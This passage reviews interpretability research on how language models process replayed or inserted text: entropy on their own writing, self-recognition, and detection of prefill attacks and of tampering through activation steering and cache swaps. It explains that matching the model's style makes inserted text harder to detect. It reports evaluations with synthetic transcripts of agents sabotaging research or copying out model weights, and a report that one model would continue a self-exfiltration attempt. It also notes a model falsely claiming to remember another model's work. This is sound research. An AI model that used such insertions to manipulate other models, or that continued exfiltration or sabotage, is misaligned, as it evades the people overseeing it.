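The conversations about consciousness and chakras both inverted Gemma's readings, but Gemma wrote neither of them, so the inversion could be an artefact of replay. Processing thousands of words it would never have produced, in turns labelled as its own, might put a model into states that never occur in ordinary use. We could then learn little about real conversations from the results.

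Lampinen and colleagues checked this by repeating the consciousness conversation with Gemma writing the replies. They kept the user's side as close to the original as they could, changing a message only where Gemma's reply required it. The readings for topic questions flipped again, so an inversion can occur even when the model writes its own replies.

### What one live conversation can establish

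This check is useful, but it covers only one conversation on one subject. There was no live version of the chakras conversation, where Gemma's answers had changed most, so nobody knows whether Gemma would have called itself a god without a script. The user's messages were also Shanahan's with small changes, so they still steered Gemma along the original conversation's course.

Lampinen and colleagues describe the changes in the live and replayed versions as "qualitatively similar". They did not test whether the two were equivalent, which would have required deciding in advance how large a difference in the margin to treat as negligible, then holding enough live conversations to rule out anything larger. They held only one, so they could not tell how much the margin varies between attempts. If Gemma's own words produced an inversion a third weaker than Claude's, or one that arrived several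 turns later, the two versions would probably still look similar.

The researchers' measurements could also hide an effect of authorship. In both versions they supplied the final "Yes" and "No" themselves, so even in the live conversation at least one of those answers was one Gemma was unlikely to choose. The margin between the two answers' scores would also stay the same if text Gemma didn't write shifted both scores equally.

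Lampinen and colleagues take the similarity as support for their role-play interpretation, since the representations changed both when Gemma was generating the conversation and when it was merely going along with it. That contrast needs care because the same tokens produce the same activations whoever wrote them, so no experiment can keep the text and context fixed and change only the writer. A comparison between a model's own replies and somebody else's involves two different texts, and any effect has to come from the words. Researchers can instead keep the text fixed and change the reader, as Asvin G. and Lindsey did.

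### Entropy and surprise in a small example

Their experiments depend on the difference between output entropy, which describes the model's prediction, and surprise, which describes the token that then appears. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 0.9 and "was" a probability of 0.1, with nothing left for any other word. The values in nats are:

| Next token | Probability *p* | Surprise, −log *p* | *p* × surprise |
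|---|---|---|---|
| is | 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.095 |
| was | 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.230 |
| **Entropy (sum)** | | | **0.325** |

If the model picks the word itself, it chooses "was" one time in ten and "is" the other nine. Its average surprise is then 0.325 nats, the same as the entropy. A writer who always chose "was" at these points would produce an average surprise of 2.303 nats, about seven times the entropy. One who always chose "is" would produce 0.105 nats, less than the model's own average. Text from another source is therefore often, but not always, more surprising to the model than its own.

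After an unexpected "was", the model might still predict the next word just as confidently as it would have after "is". Experiments are needed to show whether text the model didn't write makes it less certain about what comes next.

### Five models read one another's answers

Asvin G. and Lindsey gave five chat models the same 20 open-ended questions, such as "How do vaccines work?" and "What is consciousness?". Each model then read all five models' answers, and its output entropy was lowest on its own answers. Across the model families and sizes they tried, entropy was three to four times lower on a model's own text than on text from other sources.

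Each of the five models read every set of answers, and each had its lowest entropy on a different writer's answers. The result therefore depends on the match between reader and writer. Some models write plainer, more predictable prose than others, but if that alone explained the result, all five readers would have had their lowest entropy on the same writer's answers.

Asvin G. and Lindsey call this implicit recognition. The term is reasonable if it means only that a model's output probabilities depend on whose text it is reading. Familiar openings, a habitual way of building lists or a preferred sentence length could produce that dependence without any separate representation of "I wrote this".

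Entropy falls mainly in the assistant's role, and it falls further when the words there are the model's own. A replay therefore reproduces only part of the normal situation, because it puts the text in the right turns with the right markers but uses words that are less predictable to the model.

It would also be risky to assume that every chat model treats its own turns in the same way. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) tested 25 models for a "self-index", an internal mark that distinguishes a model's own messages from external ones, and found one in 13 of them. Size did not explain which models had it. Two models with 9 billion parameters had it at every layer, while five with 27 to 36 billion did not have it at all. This doesn't conflict with the gap Asvin G. and Lindsey found across size classes, because they were measuring output entropy.

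### The same model in different characters

"The model's own text" is too broad a category. Chat models have a default character, the helpful assistant their developers trained, and a system prompt can replace it with another. Asvin G. and Lindsey found the largest reduction in entropy under the default character. The weights are the same in every case, so the difference comes from the character the prompt sets up.

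*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) gives a way to measure how far one character's writing is from another's. For a persona *p*, the entropy gap is

Δ*H*ₚ = *H*(Assistant reading *p*'s text) − *H*(*p* reading *p*'s text)

A gap of zero means the default Assistant is no less certain when reading the persona's text than the persona is. A large gap means the Assistant is much less certain about what comes next. In a panel of ten personas, the Assistant was less likely to claim it had written the text when the gap was larger (correlation −0.88). The same relationship held in a panel of 22 personas.

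Replies that a model wrote in character become off-policy when a researcher replays them without the system prompt that set the character. The model would probably process them with higher entropy under its default character. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that even a few of a model's own opening words can raise its entropy when they follow a request that it would have answered differently.

### When the difference appears in training

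Training a model only to predict internet text doesn't teach it to treat its own writing as special, because the text was written by others and the model's predictions are never added to its input. But when the model generates replies, each token it produces becomes part of its input.

Some of the difference can appear before reinforcement learning, much of which trains a model on text that it generated itself. Asvin G. and Lindsey tested versions of OLMo 3, an open model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes versions saved after successive stages of training. They found some of the difference after two earlier stages, supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example dialogues, and direct preference optimization, in which it learns to prefer the better of two existing answers. Both methods can work entirely with text that the model did not write.

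Asvin G. and Lindsey find this surprising and don't have a full explanation. They suggest that the effect could build on itself. Fine-tuning makes a model more confident about text formatted as an assistant's reply, so more of the tokens it then generates have low surprise. If low surprise leads to lower entropy at the next token, a link they tested separately, the model's predictions narrow further. They also suggest that preference training may spread the effect beyond the assistant's turn, and they leave open whether reinforcement learning adds a different kind of recognition.

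### How an unexpected word changes the next prediction

This test kept the context fixed and changed only one token. They recorded Llama's output entropy *H*, appended a token with surprise *S*, and recorded the entropy *H*′ of the next prediction. In one example, "were" was the most probable continuation, "lived" was slightly less probable, and "built" was less probable but still made sense. They tried tokens of 20 different ranks in each context.

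They ran this on the chat-tuned Llama-3.1-70B in 20 chats, on the same model reading 50 passages of web text without a chat template, and on the base model (the version before post-training) reading the same 50 passages. The results roughly followed a straight line:

(*H*′ − *H*) / *H* ≈ *a* · (*S* − *H*) / *H* + β

The fraction on the left is the relative change in entropy. The fraction on the right is the relative excess surprise, which measures how far the token's surprise was above or below the average expected under the model's predictions. In the earlier example, the relative excess surprise is (0.105 − 0.325) / 0.325 = −0.68 for "is" and (2.303 − 0.325) / 0.325 = 6.08 for "was". The slope *a* measures how strongly entropy responds to an unexpected token, and the intercept β is the change in entropy when a token is exactly as surprising as expected.

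The slope was similar in all three conditions, so the basic response to surprise requires neither post-training nor a chat format. The intercept was close to zero for web text in both models but strongly negative in chats, so in a chat, output entropy fell even when the new token was no more predictable than the model's predictions implied.

The formula has a useful consequence for text that the model samples itself. Its average surprise equals its entropy, so the excess surprise averages out to zero:

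0.9 × (−0.68) + 0.1 × 6.08 ≈ 0

The slope then contributes nothing on average, so the expected relative change is β. With a negative β, a model's own text lowers its entropy on average. Foreign text whose surprise exceeds the entropy pushes its entropy upward.

Suppose, with invented values, that *a* = 0.1 and β = −0.2. After "is", entropy would fall by about 27%, from 0.325 to 0.238. After "was", it would rise by about 41%, to 0.458. The model would choose "is" nine times out of ten, so entropy would fall by 20% on average. A writer who kept choosing "was" would raise the entropy each time.

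We shouldn't apply this formula to every token of a long reply. A 20% fall at each step would cut entropy to about a hundredth of its starting value within 20 tokens, but real text keeps reaching points where many continuations are possible. Asvin G. and Lindsey also took the chat measurements at the end of the prompt, just before the reply begins, and the web passages had no such point. The first word of a reply may determine much of what follows, so the negative intercept may come partly from the start of a reply and partly from the chat format itself.

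A straight-line relationship also can't show what inside the model produces the change, because the appended tokens differ in meaning as well as in surprise. The researchers therefore tried to change the internal representation of surprise directly. They grouped activations by the surprise of the token the model had just read and averaged each group. Then they steered the model's activations towards one of those averages, across layers 0 to 39 of Llama's 80, without changing the text.

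Steering towards the high-surprise groups raised output entropy, and steering towards the low-surprise groups lowered it. This is good evidence that the representation of surprise affects how certain the model is about the next token. Asvin G. and Lindsey say they don't know how this happens, or what else contributes.

### Another model's replies in the same format

Comparing chats with web passages changes too many things at once to show what a replay does. Asvin G. and Lindsey therefore ran a control that kept the model and the chat format fixed but replaced the model's own replies with ones written by Qwen-2.5-3B, a much smaller model. On these replies, the model represented entropy and surprise along directions nearly orthogonal to those it used for its own text.

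Suppose a researcher trains a probe for surprise on a model's own replies, then replays another model's replies through the first model in the same chat format. The activations still vary with surprise, but in a direction almost at right angles to the probe's. The probe's score would hardly change between an expected word and a very strange one, and she could wrongly conclude that the model's activations did not reflect the difference.

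The swap changes the wording as well as the author. A 3-billion-parameter model may also give simpler or less accurate answers than a large one. We therefore can't tell how much of the rotation occurs because the model didn't write the text and how much because the text is of a different kind. Most replays also combine these two differences, so a researcher would face the same problem whichever explanation was right.

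An appendix to the paper contains similarity figures that are easy to confuse with this result but come from different comparisons. Those comparisons use the base model reading web text as the reference and cover eight quantities related to entropy and surprise. All the figures are for layer 21. A cosine of 1 means that two directions are the same, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they are opposite.

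| Condition compared with the base model reading web text | Cosine similarity at layer 21 |
|---|---|
| Chat-tuned model reading the same web text | 0.33 to 0.74 for seven quantities, 0.07 for one |
| Chat-tuned model's own replies in chat format | −0.06 to −0.38 for all eight |

In the top row, only the model's training differs, and the directions are still mostly similar. In the bottom row, the training, text and format all differ, so we can't attribute the negative values to authorship. The Qwen control isolates the change in replies much better, because the trained model and the format stay the same.

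The appendix gives some reason for optimism about training new probes. Besides the directions, the researchers compared how the group averages were arranged relative to one another, using a measure that ignores rotation. Between the base model and the chat-tuned model's own replies, the arrangement stayed similar for six of the eight quantities, which scored at least 0.79 out of 1. The information was often organised in much the same way but pointed in a new direction, so a probe trained in the new setting might recover it. For the other two quantities, which scored 0.16 and 0.23, the arrangement had changed too.

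### A readable direction with almost no effect

Asvin G. and Lindsey found the same gap between reading and steering for uncertainty that Jayabahu found for the secret bit. They could decode the entropy of the model's upcoming prediction from its activations, but steering along the directions they used for decoding hardly changed that entropy.

In eight chats and eight web passages, they steered towards groups whose entropy ranged from 0 to 0.93 nats. If the representation controlled the model's uncertainty, output entropy should have changed by about as much as the target did, giving a slope near 1. It changed by only 0.04 nats in the chats (slope 0.011) and 0.06 nats in the web passages (slope 0.035). Steering along the surprise directions over a comparable range changed entropy by roughly the expected amount.

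The two steering tests used different settings. For surprise, the researchers pushed activations halfway from the overall average to the target group, in layers 0 to 39. For entropy, they pushed 1.5 times that distance, in layers 4 to 20. The entropy directions might have had more effect in later layers, but the stronger push had almost no effect, which suggests that these directions mostly reflect how uncertain the model is and do little to determine it.

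### Predictable text that the model did not write

Researchers can often measure how foreign a script is to a model by computing how improbable its words are under that model, but there are clear exceptions.

*LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) compares models' own summaries of 8,192 news articles with human-written reference summaries. The researchers tried to tell the two apart with classifiers trained on activations and with perplexity, which is the exponential of the average surprise per token. The activation classifiers did consistently better. For Ministral-3-8B-Instruct, the human summaries tended to have lower perplexity than the model's own, so perplexity mostly ranked the texts the wrong way round.

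Famous texts are another exception. The model in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* had very low entropy when reading Shakespeare or the Declaration of Independence because it had memorized them, yet it almost never claimed to have written them. A model's own text can also be improbable if it was generated at a high temperature, a setting that makes the software pick unlikely tokens more often. The model claimed authorship of its own text with a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88 when the text was generated at normal settings, but this probability fell sharply for text generated at temperatures of 2.5 and above.

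Those claims are explicit judgments, which may depend on different computations from the entropy changes. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024), an earlier study of Llama 3 8B, found no correlation between the model's judgments of authorship and the text's perplexity. Surprise is still worth computing for a replay, but it can't establish who wrote the text.

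A probe that identifies a text's author may be detecting ordinary differences in vocabulary that have nothing to do with how the model processes its own writing. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) had six open models and their post-trained versions process German texts written by humans or by AI. Probes on the activations could separate the two well, but so could simple classifiers that used only words and short word sequences.

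### Why an inversion might survive a change of author

The two main findings involve readings that depend on different properties of the text, which may explain why they seem to conflict. Gemma's factuality readings inverted both when Claude wrote the replies and when Gemma did, while the entropy and surprise directions in Asvin G. and Lindsey's control changed a great deal when another model wrote the replies.

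The factuality margin depends on how a model represents a claim, such as the claim that it has subjective experiences. Surprise depends on the exact words, which can differ greatly between Claude and Gemma even when both make that claim at the same point in a conversation. If Claude writes "I find myself wondering" where Gemma would have written "That is a fascinating question", the next few tokens may be very surprising to Gemma even though the claim is the same. Changing the author could therefore invalidate a measurement of the model's confidence while leaving a measurement of the conversation's subject valid.

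The geometry allows this too. Suppose that replacing the author changes the activation at a true answer by a vector δ⁺ and at the matching false answer by δ⁻. For a factuality probe with weights *w*, the contribution of that question to the margin changes by

*w* · (δ⁺ − δ⁻)

This is zero if the two changes are equal or their difference is at right angles to *w*. With thousands of dimensions, a change can easily be large without a factuality probe detecting it. Foreign text could make Gemma much less certain about the next word without changing the ranking of its "Yes" and "No" answers.

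This explanation is an inference. The factuality results come mainly from Gemma, and the detailed results on entropy and surprise come from Llama. No published study appears to have measured both content and confidence readings on the same live and replayed transcripts.

The closest evidence comes from work on hallucinations, which are false or invented details in a model's output. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, asked five chat models for long, detailed answers. They had Claude search the web and mark which names, dates, citations and similar details were supported. For each model, they trained a detector on the activations from that model's own answers, then tested it on answers by the other four.

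The detectors worked almost as well on other models' text. Their AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the score on the model's own text, which was about 0.90 for Llama 3.3 70B. Training a detector for Mistral-Small-24B on answers written by Llama 3.1 8B, instead of on Mistral's own answers, also changed its score by no more than 0.02. Obeso and colleagues conclude that the detectors mostly pick up features of factuality that don't depend on which model wrote the text.

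This supports the view that a reading about content can still hold when the text has a different author, but it doesn't directly test the Gemma result. All the text came from chat models answering the same kind of factual request, so their writing was probably more alike than a chat model's and a human scriptwriter's would be. The detectors also included small trainable additions to the model's weights, which made them more flexible than a fixed linear probe. And the answers were not long conversations that drew the model into a role, so a detector could recognise an invented citation in anyone's text and still fail once a model has spent 20 turns claiming to be a god.

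Obeso and colleagues also tried to detect hallucinations from output entropy and perplexity. Both had an AUROC of about 0.71 on long factual answers by Llama 3.3 70B, but they report these results only for a model reading its own text. With results for the other models' answers, they could have checked whether these confidence measures degraded more than the content detectors.

Another way to reconcile the findings is that authorship does affect factuality readings, but a single live conversation was too little to show it. Replays might understate the change that happens in live conversations, because a model that assigns low probability to its supposed replies might adapt less strongly to the role. Or they might exaggerate the change, because a script could push the model further than its own replies would have.

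To help decide between these explanations, researchers could measure the factuality margin, entropy and surprise in several live and replayed conversations on the same subject. If the inference is right, the margins should change in much the same way in both versions, while the directions for surprise differ. If the margins differ too, the size of the inversion in a replay would depend partly on whose words the researchers chose.

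## Can a model tell that it did not write the replies attributed to it?

Some models can sometimes tell that they did not write a reply attributed to them, mostly when asked. Chat models' predictions have lower entropy on their own text, but this need not lead them to comment on who wrote a reply. Wang and colleagues tested models for explicit prefill awareness, their term for a model's ability to distinguish its own earlier output from text that someone else inserted or edited. Claude Opus 4.5, the Anthropic model they studied most closely, flagged between 9% and 35% of the texts that argued against its preferences, depending on where the researchers put them, and none of the untouched texts.

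### Flagging an insertion and resisting it

Wang and colleagues used questions with almost nothing at stake, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. This avoids a problem with harmful scripts, which a model may refuse to continue because of the harm rather than because it didn't write them. GPT-5 wrote 3,000 questions, and 1,527 remained after the researchers removed duplicates. They asked each model every question in seven wordings and kept only the questions it answered the same way every time. Opus 4.5 gave consistent answers to 652 questions. Eight models had enough stable preferences for the main tests.

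The researchers then inserted text into the model's reasoning, at the start of its reply, or as a complete earlier reply. The text argued for either the option the model preferred or the one it didn't. In the main tests, the model itself had written the text when told to argue for a given option, so the text was off-policy because of its context, not its author. With Claude, "reasoning" means a thinking block in the visible reply, which is only a stand-in for the hidden reasoning the model normally produces.

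After the model had continued from the inserted text, the researchers measured detection and resistance. To measure detection, they asked the model whether any of its earlier content had come from someone else, requiring an immediate answer of "me" or "not me". To measure resistance, they had GPT-5 judge whether the model's final choice differed from the one the inserted text supported.

The detection score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of inserted texts that the model flags and the share of untouched texts that it leaves alone. Guessing at random or always answering "me" gives 50%. Opus 4.5 scored 67.6% on inserted reasoning that argued against its preference. It raised no false alarms, so it must have flagged about 35% of the insertions ((35.2 + 100) / 2 = 67.6). It resisted 48.6% of the insertions.

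The table shows how often the two coincided in those trials. Wang and colleagues report the 25% and 11% figures, and the other two values can be calculated from the totals.

| Opus 4.5, altered reasoning | Resisted the inserted position | Followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Answered "not me" | 24% | 11% |
| Answered "me" | 25% | 40% |

In more than a third of trials, Opus flagged the inserted text or changed its answer, but not both. When the researchers inserted the opening words of a reply, the usual mismatch was to flag the text but follow it anyway (28% of trials). When they inserted an earlier reply, Opus more often changed its answer without flagging anything (also 28%).

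Across all models, kinds of insertion and directions of argument, the correlation between detection and resistance was only 0.08. This compares overall rates, so a model that flags many insertions is hardly more likely to resist many. Within a single model, the two can still be related. According to the figures in the table, Opus resisted about two thirds of the altered reasoning it flagged and under 40% of the altered reasoning it didn't flag.

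The detection rates also depend heavily on the prompt. Under the strongest prompting that Wang and colleagues tried, Opus detected 95% of the altered reasoning. When they didn't mention prefill attacks and asked Opus only whether it had written every word, detection fell for every kind of insertion. A warning at the start of the conversation raised detection by 24 to 28 percentage points and resistance by 17 to 45, but it also made Opus more likely to doubt its own words. When its earlier reply had not been altered, Opus abandoned its position 12% of the time, up from 1%. The 35% figure therefore underestimates what Opus can detect with help, and probably overestimates what it would mention unprompted.

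### Style and preference

To find out what the models were responding to, Wang and colleagues had other models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3.2, reword the inserted texts while keeping the position and arguments the same. They could then compare the effect of another model's style with the effect of an unwelcome opinion.

They report these effects as odds ratios. An outcome with probability *p* has odds of *p* / (1 − *p*), and the odds ratio is the factor by which a change multiplies those odds.

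| Claude Opus 4.5 | Odds ratio for detection | Odds ratio for resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Another model reworded the text | 4.73 | 1.60 |
| The text argued against the model's preference | 1.74 | 32.4 |

A ratio of 4.73 would raise a detection rate of 20% to about 54%, while a ratio of 1.74 would raise it only to about 30%. Style therefore mattered most for whether Opus flagged a text, and preference for whether it went along with it. The ratio of 1.60 is also doubtful, because the effect almost disappeared when the researchers accounted for some questions being easier to resist than others.

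Preference had the larger effect on resistance in all eight models. The effect of style on detection was less general. It was strong in the three Claude models, but rewording made no difference to Gemini 3 Flash, which responded more to the direction of the argument. The other four, including Gemma 3 27B, hardly ever flagged anything. To check whether those four could flag text at all, Wang and colleagues had the inserted text rewritten in absurd styles. Gemma flagged 1% of texts in shouted capitals, 33% in pirate dialect and 96% in a cutesy internet style full of stutters and misspellings. Gemma could therefore react to style if it was strange enough, though such text may also draw a model into role-play, where its answer means something else.

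Imitating the model's style makes inserted text harder for it to detect. When the researchers showed the model five of its own untouched answers before it wrote the text to insert, Opus's detection rate fell from about a third to 6% for reasoning, from 35% to zero for openings, and from 9% to zero for earlier replies.

Opus's explanations cite other cues besides style. Wang and colleagues had another Claude model sort the explanations from 2,322 cases where Opus had flagged a text. When the reasoning had been altered, 97% cited an unusual structure, mainly the visible thinking block, which Opus rarely produces for a casual question. When an opening had been inserted, 77% cited a style unlike Opus's own. When an earlier reply had been inserted, 69% cited style and half cited a contradiction between that reply and the final answer, often because Opus had just reversed its position. Resistance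 may therefore sometimes lead to detection, rather than the reverse, with Opus first departing from the text and then treating the departure as a sign of tampering.

The gap between resistance and detection was even wider on more serious questions. On 331 questions about ethics and power-seeking, Opus resisted 86.8% of altered reasoning, but its balanced accuracy for detection fell to 52.7%, close to guessing. In one case, an inserted reply condemned someone for waking a niece for school. Opus reversed the verdict but still accepted the reply as its own, writing, "My first response was overthinking it to an absurd degree."

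### Misaligned transcripts without a control

Wang and colleagues also tested detection in an evaluation of whether models continue misconduct. They used 500 synthetic transcripts in which an AI agent did things like sabotaging research or copying out a model's weights. They cut off each transcript in its last quarter, presented the earlier actions as the tested model's own, and let the model take the next step. Then they asked the model who had produced the earlier messages. Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88% of the transcripts.

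The 88% is the highest rate they report for an ordinary question in a realistic setting, and also the hardest to interpret. A fair test needs similar transcripts that Opus did write, which are hard to obtain. Without them, nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate, and a model that disowned all bad behaviour would score 100%. Objectionable content alone probably doesn't explain the 88%, because the result on the ethical questions was near chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the agent transcripts, which were much longer and contained tool calls in a format that Opus may not use.

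The result still makes the evaluation less reassuring. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misconduct in about 94% of cases, and newer models generally did better than older ones. The newer models may be better behaved, or better at recognising that the misconduct wasn't theirs. The difference could matter in practice, and Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, in which Anthropic reported that the model would generally continue an attempt to copy itself elsewhere once it believed it had started one.

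### Successful work and hidden tags

For harmless tasks, the researchers could include transcripts that each model had written. The transcripts covered software repairs from the SWE-bench benchmark, office-style agent tasks, and everyday chats. Six models produced them, and the researchers then asked models whether the work was theirs.

| Balanced accuracy, basic wording of the question | Software repairs | Agent tasks | Chats |
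|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 50.0% | 52.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.3% | 49.3% | 49.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 73.0% | 74.0% |

Of the three settings, Opus 4.5 did well only on software and GPT-5.2 only on the other two. A general sense of authorship should have helped a model in all three. Changing the question also changed the ranking. When the researchers described how prefill attacks work and what signs to look for, Opus 4.6's score on software repairs rose from 54.3% to 86.3%. Inviting Opus 4.5 to reason first lowered its score on the same task from 80.0% to 52.2%.

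Some of the cues had nothing to do with authorship. Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a software repair if it had succeeded. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that ended with a passing test and explained, "I remember the whole thinking process," though it could not have had such a memory. Opus 4.6 did nearly the opposite on software tasks, disowning most of its own successful repairs as well as other models'.

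Inspect had added hidden tags containing an encoded message identifier to GPT-5.2's messages, which gave Opus 4.5 another cue. Opus sometimes cited the tags as proof that it hadn't written the messages. It was right, but the evidence came from a careless file conversion. Removing the tags changed Opus's attribution rate by 24 percentage points on chats and by about 8 points in the opposite direction on software repairs.

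### Finding the odd reply

These tests can't rank models fairly because each model had produced different transcripts. So Wang and colleagues also gave 14 models the same 198 conversations from public datasets. They left one of the assistant's replies unchanged in some versions and replaced it with a reply from another source in others. Each model rated from 0 to 100 how likely that reply was to have a different origin from the others.

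Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80. Several older GPT models scored below 0.5, which means they rated the original replies as more suspicious than the replacements. Scores varied little with who had written the replacement. But none of the tested models had written the surrounding conversation, so the score measures how well a model finds a reply that doesn't match the others. A model could be good at that and still fail to recognise its own writing. In a complete replay, where a single author other than the model wrote all the assistant's turns, there may be no mismatched reply to find.

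When the researchers simply asked the models to continue, each model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its continuations. For example, one conversation about a Holocaust denier contained a reply about LangChain, an unrelated software tool. Claude Sonnet 4 put the probability of tampering at 100 when asked, but when told to continue, it went on with the original subject and didn't mention the intrusion. A model's failure to mention tampering during a replay is therefore very weak evidence that it takes the text for its own.

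The newest models in these tests were Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, so the rates may not hold for their successors.

### Choosing a topic before the first word

Wang and colleagues observed only behaviour, but Asvin G. and Lindsey examined the internals of Llama-3.1-70B to find out what an authorship judgment depends on. They suspected that a chat model plans its reply before it begins, and could then compare the reply attributed to it with that plan.

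The experiment started with eight open requests, such as to think of a food, a sport or a philosopher, and sampled 50 answers to each. In every category, the chat model repeated the same few topics much more often than the base model did. Most other topics would therefore be unexpected, though the narrow range of answers doesn't show when the model chooses its topic.

Next, they placed openings such as "Haggis is" either after the specific request that had produced them or after the open one, and measured output entropy over roughly the next 300 tokens. Entropy was higher after the open request in all eight categories, as expected if the opening conflicts with a topic the model has already chosen. (One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but the abstract, section heading, figure caption and discussion all report that entropy rises.) The base model showed the opposite pattern on the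 same texts, which suggests that the increase isn't simply due to the open request allowing more varied answers. For a model without a preferred food, the opening probably just narrows the possibilities.

### Changing the verdict without changing the text

To test whether Llama could explicitly detect text it had not written, Asvin G. and Lindsey told it there was a 50% chance that they had written the beginning of its answer. Llama had to answer the user's request, check its answer for signs of this, and say whether they had written the beginning. They then replaced the key-value cache for the user's request without changing any of the visible text.

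When Llama had chosen a food itself, swapping in the cache for "Describe haggis" could make it say the answer was not its own. The researchers produced this false alarm in all eight categories, though they had to make the swap at different stages.

They also tried the reverse, inserting the haggis opening after the open request, an insertion Llama normally flagged. They then removed the conflict by replacing the cache for the request with the haggis version. They tested the five categories where short insertions reliably triggered detection. Before the replacement, Llama gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. Afterwards, the probability was below 0.01 in four categories and 0.16 in the fifth, chemical elements.

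The replacement still worked when the researchers waited until Llama had finished its answer and was about to examine it. By then, the activations for the answer already existed, so the new cache could not affect them. Llama can therefore make the comparison when asked for a verdict, without having marked the answer as foreign while processing it.

Asvin G. and Lindsey also tested whether the verdict used the surprise representation that influences output entropy. At each layer, they calculated how much the replacement changed the output of attention. If *d* is that change and *P* projects a vector onto the directions for surprise and entropy, then

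*d* = *Pd* + (*d* − *Pd*)

Adding only *Pd* did not change the verdict. Adding only the remainder, *d* − *Pd*, had the same effect as the full replacement. The explicit verdict therefore depends on something other than the surprise signal, so a model's entropy can respond to foreign text while its verdict is "not prefilled", or the reverse. But the remainder covers far more dimensions than *Pd*, so the test rules out the surprise signal as the basis for the verdict without identifying the actual basis.

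Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret the results as a comparison between a stored intention and the reply. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the model compares the reply with the request. The cache at the user's request holds information about the request itself as well as any plan for answering it. After the replacement, later positions attend to a request about haggis followed by an answer about, say, pizza. Anyone reading such a transcript would suspect that something was wrong, without knowing what the author had intended. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change the plan without changing the request.

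### Planting a word in Claude

An earlier experiment, in Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), came closer to doing that. Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. He then filled in a random word, such as "bread", as the model's answer and asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say that. The models usually replied that it was an accident.

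Lindsey had made a vector for each word. For "bread", he recorded Claude's activation just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for other words. He then added this vector to the activations at the original sentence, before the inserted answer, and asked the same question. Claude often accepted "bread" as intentional and made up a reason why the sentence had brought it to mind.

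Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words and counted how often Claude called the answer an accident. As a control, he used a vector for an unrelated word. He also tried adding the right vector later, when Claude was asked whether it had meant the answer. This did not have a similar effect, so it is unlikely that the vector simply made Claude more agreeable about the word. He checked that Claude could still repeat the sentence correctly, so the vector had not overwritten what it was reading. The effect was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested.

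Lindsey concludes that these models use their earlier activations to judge whether they were responsible for a word. This is better evidence for a stored intention than the Llama experiment, because Claude could still read the request. But the added vector may have made "bread" seem naturally related to the sentence, and Claude could then have inferred afresh that the word was likely. Lindsey treats recalling an intention and inferring one afresh as ends of a spectrum, since a model can draw on anything between the raw text and a finished prediction.

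The experiment is one of several tests of introspection, and attempts to replicate the others have had mixed results. In the best-known test, Lindsey added a concept vector to Claude's activations and asked whether it detected an "injected thought". Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports a similar detection signal in the open model Qwen-32B, where it appears in the middle layers and weakens before the output. An independent attempt on Llama 3.1 405B never succeeded in 400 trials, but it tried only two concepts and ran the model at reduced numerical precision. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) summarises work by Lederman and Mahowald, who argue that models can detect that something is unusual without being able to say what it is.

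These tests require more than recognising an inserted word, because the model must also name a concept that appears nowhere in the text. The failure on the largest Llama therefore doesn't refute the "bread" result, and the smaller Llama could report insertions well enough for Asvin G. and Lindsey to study how it did so. The disagreement does affect how to interpret an answer of "not me". *Can LLMs Introspect?* accepts that models can detect interference and asks whether they represent their own state or merely react to an irregularity and then report it. In either case, a model that detects an odd word could correctly answer that it didn't write it.

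### A vector for "self"

Ackerman and Panickssery found that perplexity poorly predicted whether Llama 3 8B would judge a text to be its own. They also identified a "self" vector that controls these judgments. Pushing the model's activations along this vector makes it more likely to say it wrote a text, and pushing them the opposite way makes it more likely to deny it.

Asvin G. and Lindsey think their results may explain why perplexity failed. Output entropy is closely related to perplexity and responds to surprise, but explicit judgments use a separate mechanism, so there is no reason for perplexity to match them. Nobody has shown that the "self" vector is part of the comparison Asvin G. and Lindsey found in the larger Llama. The vector could represent authorship, or it could act later, on the decision to say "mine".

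The vector is a reason for caution about using such answers as measurements. Researchers can now change a model's verdict without changing the text in question, by steering the model, replacing its cache or planting a word. The reasons a model gives are no more reliable as evidence. In one transcript that Asvin G. and Lindsey print, Llama correctly identified an insertion and explained that the first sentence was "a bit more poetic than my usual tone". But in their cache experiments, they could reverse the verdict by changing the topic of the request while keeping the tone the same.

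### What a denial means for a replay

If a model detects text it didn't write in the replies attributed to it, it may process the rest of the conversation differently. Researchers who replay transcripts can't determine how differently just by asking the model.

The replies may affect a model even if it accepts them as its own. Opus often returned to its own preference without flagging anything. Gemma 3 27B, which Lampinen and colleagues used for most of their replays, almost never flagged ordinary insertions, but it was much more likely to resist text that went against its preferences. If asked, Gemma would probably have accepted Claude's remarks about consciousness as its own, but that would be little evidence of whether those remarks left its activations in an unusual state.

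Even if the model disowns the replies, the activations recorded earlier may be ordinary, because the late cache replacement showed that Llama can work out its verdict when it needs one. But asking about authorship can affect everything that follows, because it reveals to the model that somebody may have tampered with the conversation. Researchers should therefore ask on a separate branch of the replay, as they do with questions about qualia.

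To measure factuality, Lampinen and colleagues inserted the answers "Yes" and "No", much as Lindsey's test inserted "bread". If Gemma, like Llama, represents how surprising the token it has just read is, the activation at the answer could reflect how unexpected the answer was as well as whether it was true. After a long role-play, the false answer may be the expected one, and the output of a probe that had partly learned to detect expectedness would then reverse.

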